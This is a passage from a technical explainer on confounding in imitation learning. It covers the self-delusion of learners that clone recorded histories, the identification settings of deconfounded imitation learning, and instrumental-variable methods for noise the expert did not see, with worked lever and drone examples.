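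For a learner trained only on recordings, the bound adds up the mismatches over the whole episode. Swamy and colleagues prove that in some problems the loss is about as large as this bound, even though the mismatch on the expert's recordings disappears over time.

### Mistaking one's own actions for the expert's

The recordings mislead the learner because it treats its own actions as evidence about the context, when only the expert's actions are. *Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Vuorio, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that infers from its own high speed that there can't be ice on the road. That inference would be reasonable if the driver were a human who had heard the weather forecast.

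When the expert produced the history h, the right belief about the context is

Pr(x|h) ∝ ρ_e(x) Π_t π_e(a_t|s_t,x) P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t,x).

When the learner produced the history without seeing x, the factors π_e(a_t|s_t,x) should drop out. A learner that clones recorded histories keeps them, because they improve its predictions on the recordings.

Vuorio and colleagues use a game with five levers, one of which is special. A pull succeeds with probability 3/4 on the special lever and 1/4 on any other. The expert pulls the special lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the learner tries lever 1 and fails. The failure should divide the odds that lever 1 is special, relative to each other lever, by 3. But a learner that treats its own pull as if the expert had made it also multiplies those odds by 6, so they double. The table shows the learner's belief that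 lever 1 is special after repeated failures.

| Failed pulls of lever 1 | Counting own pulls as the expert's | Using only the results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.01 |

The more often lever 1 fails, the more confident the learner becomes that it is the special lever. More reliable feedback can remove this mistake. If the special lever succeeded 95% of the time and the others 5%, a failure would divide the odds by 19, which outweighs the factor of 6. This helps explain why Swamy and colleagues found, in a similar game, that a small change in the reliability of the feedback or the expert could decide whether a learner trained on recordings matched the expert or kept repeating its first choice. The learner that practised in the environment matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

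They found a related pattern with simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known only to the expert. A behaviour-cloning learner performed worse on average when it was given the last five steps of history. The performance of a learner trained partly on expert labels for its own attempts did not drop as sharply.

### Three settings that identify a usable policy

Vuorio and colleagues aim for the policy that mixes the expert's policies according to the corrected belief, which ignores the learner's own choices. They describe three settings in which data can identify this policy, and prove the result for the first two:

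- **Demonstrations alone** are enough if every episode visits every state-action pair infinitely often. Each episode then reveals both the dynamics and the expert's policy for its context.
- **Demonstrations plus exploration** are enough if the learner's own exploratory episodes cover all state-action pairs in this way and the expert's transitions reveal the context. The learner works out the possible dynamics by exploring, uses them to infer the context of each demonstration, and then clones the expert for each inferred context.
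- **Expert queries** can identify the policy even when exploration can't cover everything, for example because some states are impossible to leave. The learner acts, and an expert who knows the context says what it would have done. Ortega and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that training on such answers leads to this policy.

This learner only has to recognise which kind of dynamics it is facing. It doesn't have to match groups of episodes to named contexts, as a learner who sees the context at deployment must. These results don't cover contexts that affect only the reward, such as a user's goal, because the learner can't identify them from the dynamics.

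The learner's policy can approach the expert's over time only if the learner's own experience reveals the context and the expert pursues the same reward in every context. Even then, imitation may not produce the best policy available. If the learner in the one-step coin game could look at the coin for a 0.1 reduction in reward, it would earn 0.9 instead of 0.5. Imitation wouldn't teach it to look, because an expert who already sees the coin never takes that action.

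In the experiment with five levers, the learner explored by pulling levers at random. Over episodes of 100 pulls, it closely followed the corrected policy and approached the expert's behaviour, while ordinary cloning did not. This first version of the work includes no experiments on more complex problems.

### Noise that the expert did not see

Some hidden variables affect the recorded actions without informing the expert's decisions. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* uses airline pricing as an example. Pricing experts know about holidays and local events that the records omit, and a learner should try to infer these. Fluctuating operating costs also change the final price, but the experts don't know these costs when they set the profit margin, so a learner should not imitate the effect of the costs.

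Such noise biases behaviour cloning when it lasts more than one step. Suppose a drone starts at position z, and a gust w moves it to s = z + w. The pilot tries to correct half of the deviation from zero, but the gust keeps blowing, so the recorded movement is a = −0.5s + w. The four cases below are equally likely.

| Start z | Gust w | Position s | Recorded movement a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
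| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The average movement is 0 at every position s, so behaviour cloning produces a policy that never corrects anything. If we group the cases by starting position z, the gust averages to zero in each group. For z = 1, the average position is 1 and the average movement is −0.5. For z = −1, the averages are −1 and 0.5. In both groups the average movement is −0.5 times the average position, which gives the pilot's rule, a = −0.5s.

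The starting position serves here as an instrumental variable. It is related to the current position, has no connection with the gust, and affects the movement only through the current position. The paper on airline pricing uses the history up to k steps ago, h_{t−k}, in the same way. It assumes that the noise adds to the expert's intended action, averages to zero, and is unrelated to anything k or more steps back. The learner then looks for a history-based policy π_h that satisfies

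E[ a_t − π_h(h_t) | h_{t−k} ] = 0.

Here π_h(h_t) is the expert's average intended action given the history. This average can be a bad action. If the expert passes an obstacle on the left in one context and on the right in another, the average leads straight into the obstacle. The target is also computed as if the expert had chosen the actions in the history, so the method removes the bias caused by noise but not the error in the lever game.

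The paper bounds the learner's total loss over T steps by T²(cνε + 2δ), where ε is the error in solving the equation, ν measures how weak the instrument is, c depends on the noise, and δ measures how much the history leaves unknown about what the expert saw. The instrument gets weaker as k grows.

The experiments used 40 recorded trajectories of 500 steps each, in a pricing simulation and on three simulated robots. The new method came closest to the expert. In the pricing task, behaviour cloning did little better than acting at random, and when the noise lasted 20 steps, the new method barely outperformed an instrumental method that does not try to infer what the expert saw.

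The learner must know k or an upper bound on it. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, show that using the previous state as the instrument clearly worsens the learned policy when the noise lasts longer than assumed. To find an earlier state that is a valid instrument, they propose fitting a policy with each candidate state as the instrument, then testing whether the unexplained part of the action is independent of that state.

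In a linear system where all the noise is Gaussian, every candidate passes the test, including the invalid ones. The fit already makes the unexplained part uncorrelated with the candidate, and jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent. Zeng and colleagues tried the test in three simulated environments, with noise lasting three to seven steps. With enough trajectories, it picked a valid state more than 80% of the time in all three.

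Both methods assume that the noise is added to the intended action. According to the paper on airline pricing, this assumption typically fails in healthcare, where hidden influences tend to act non-linearly.
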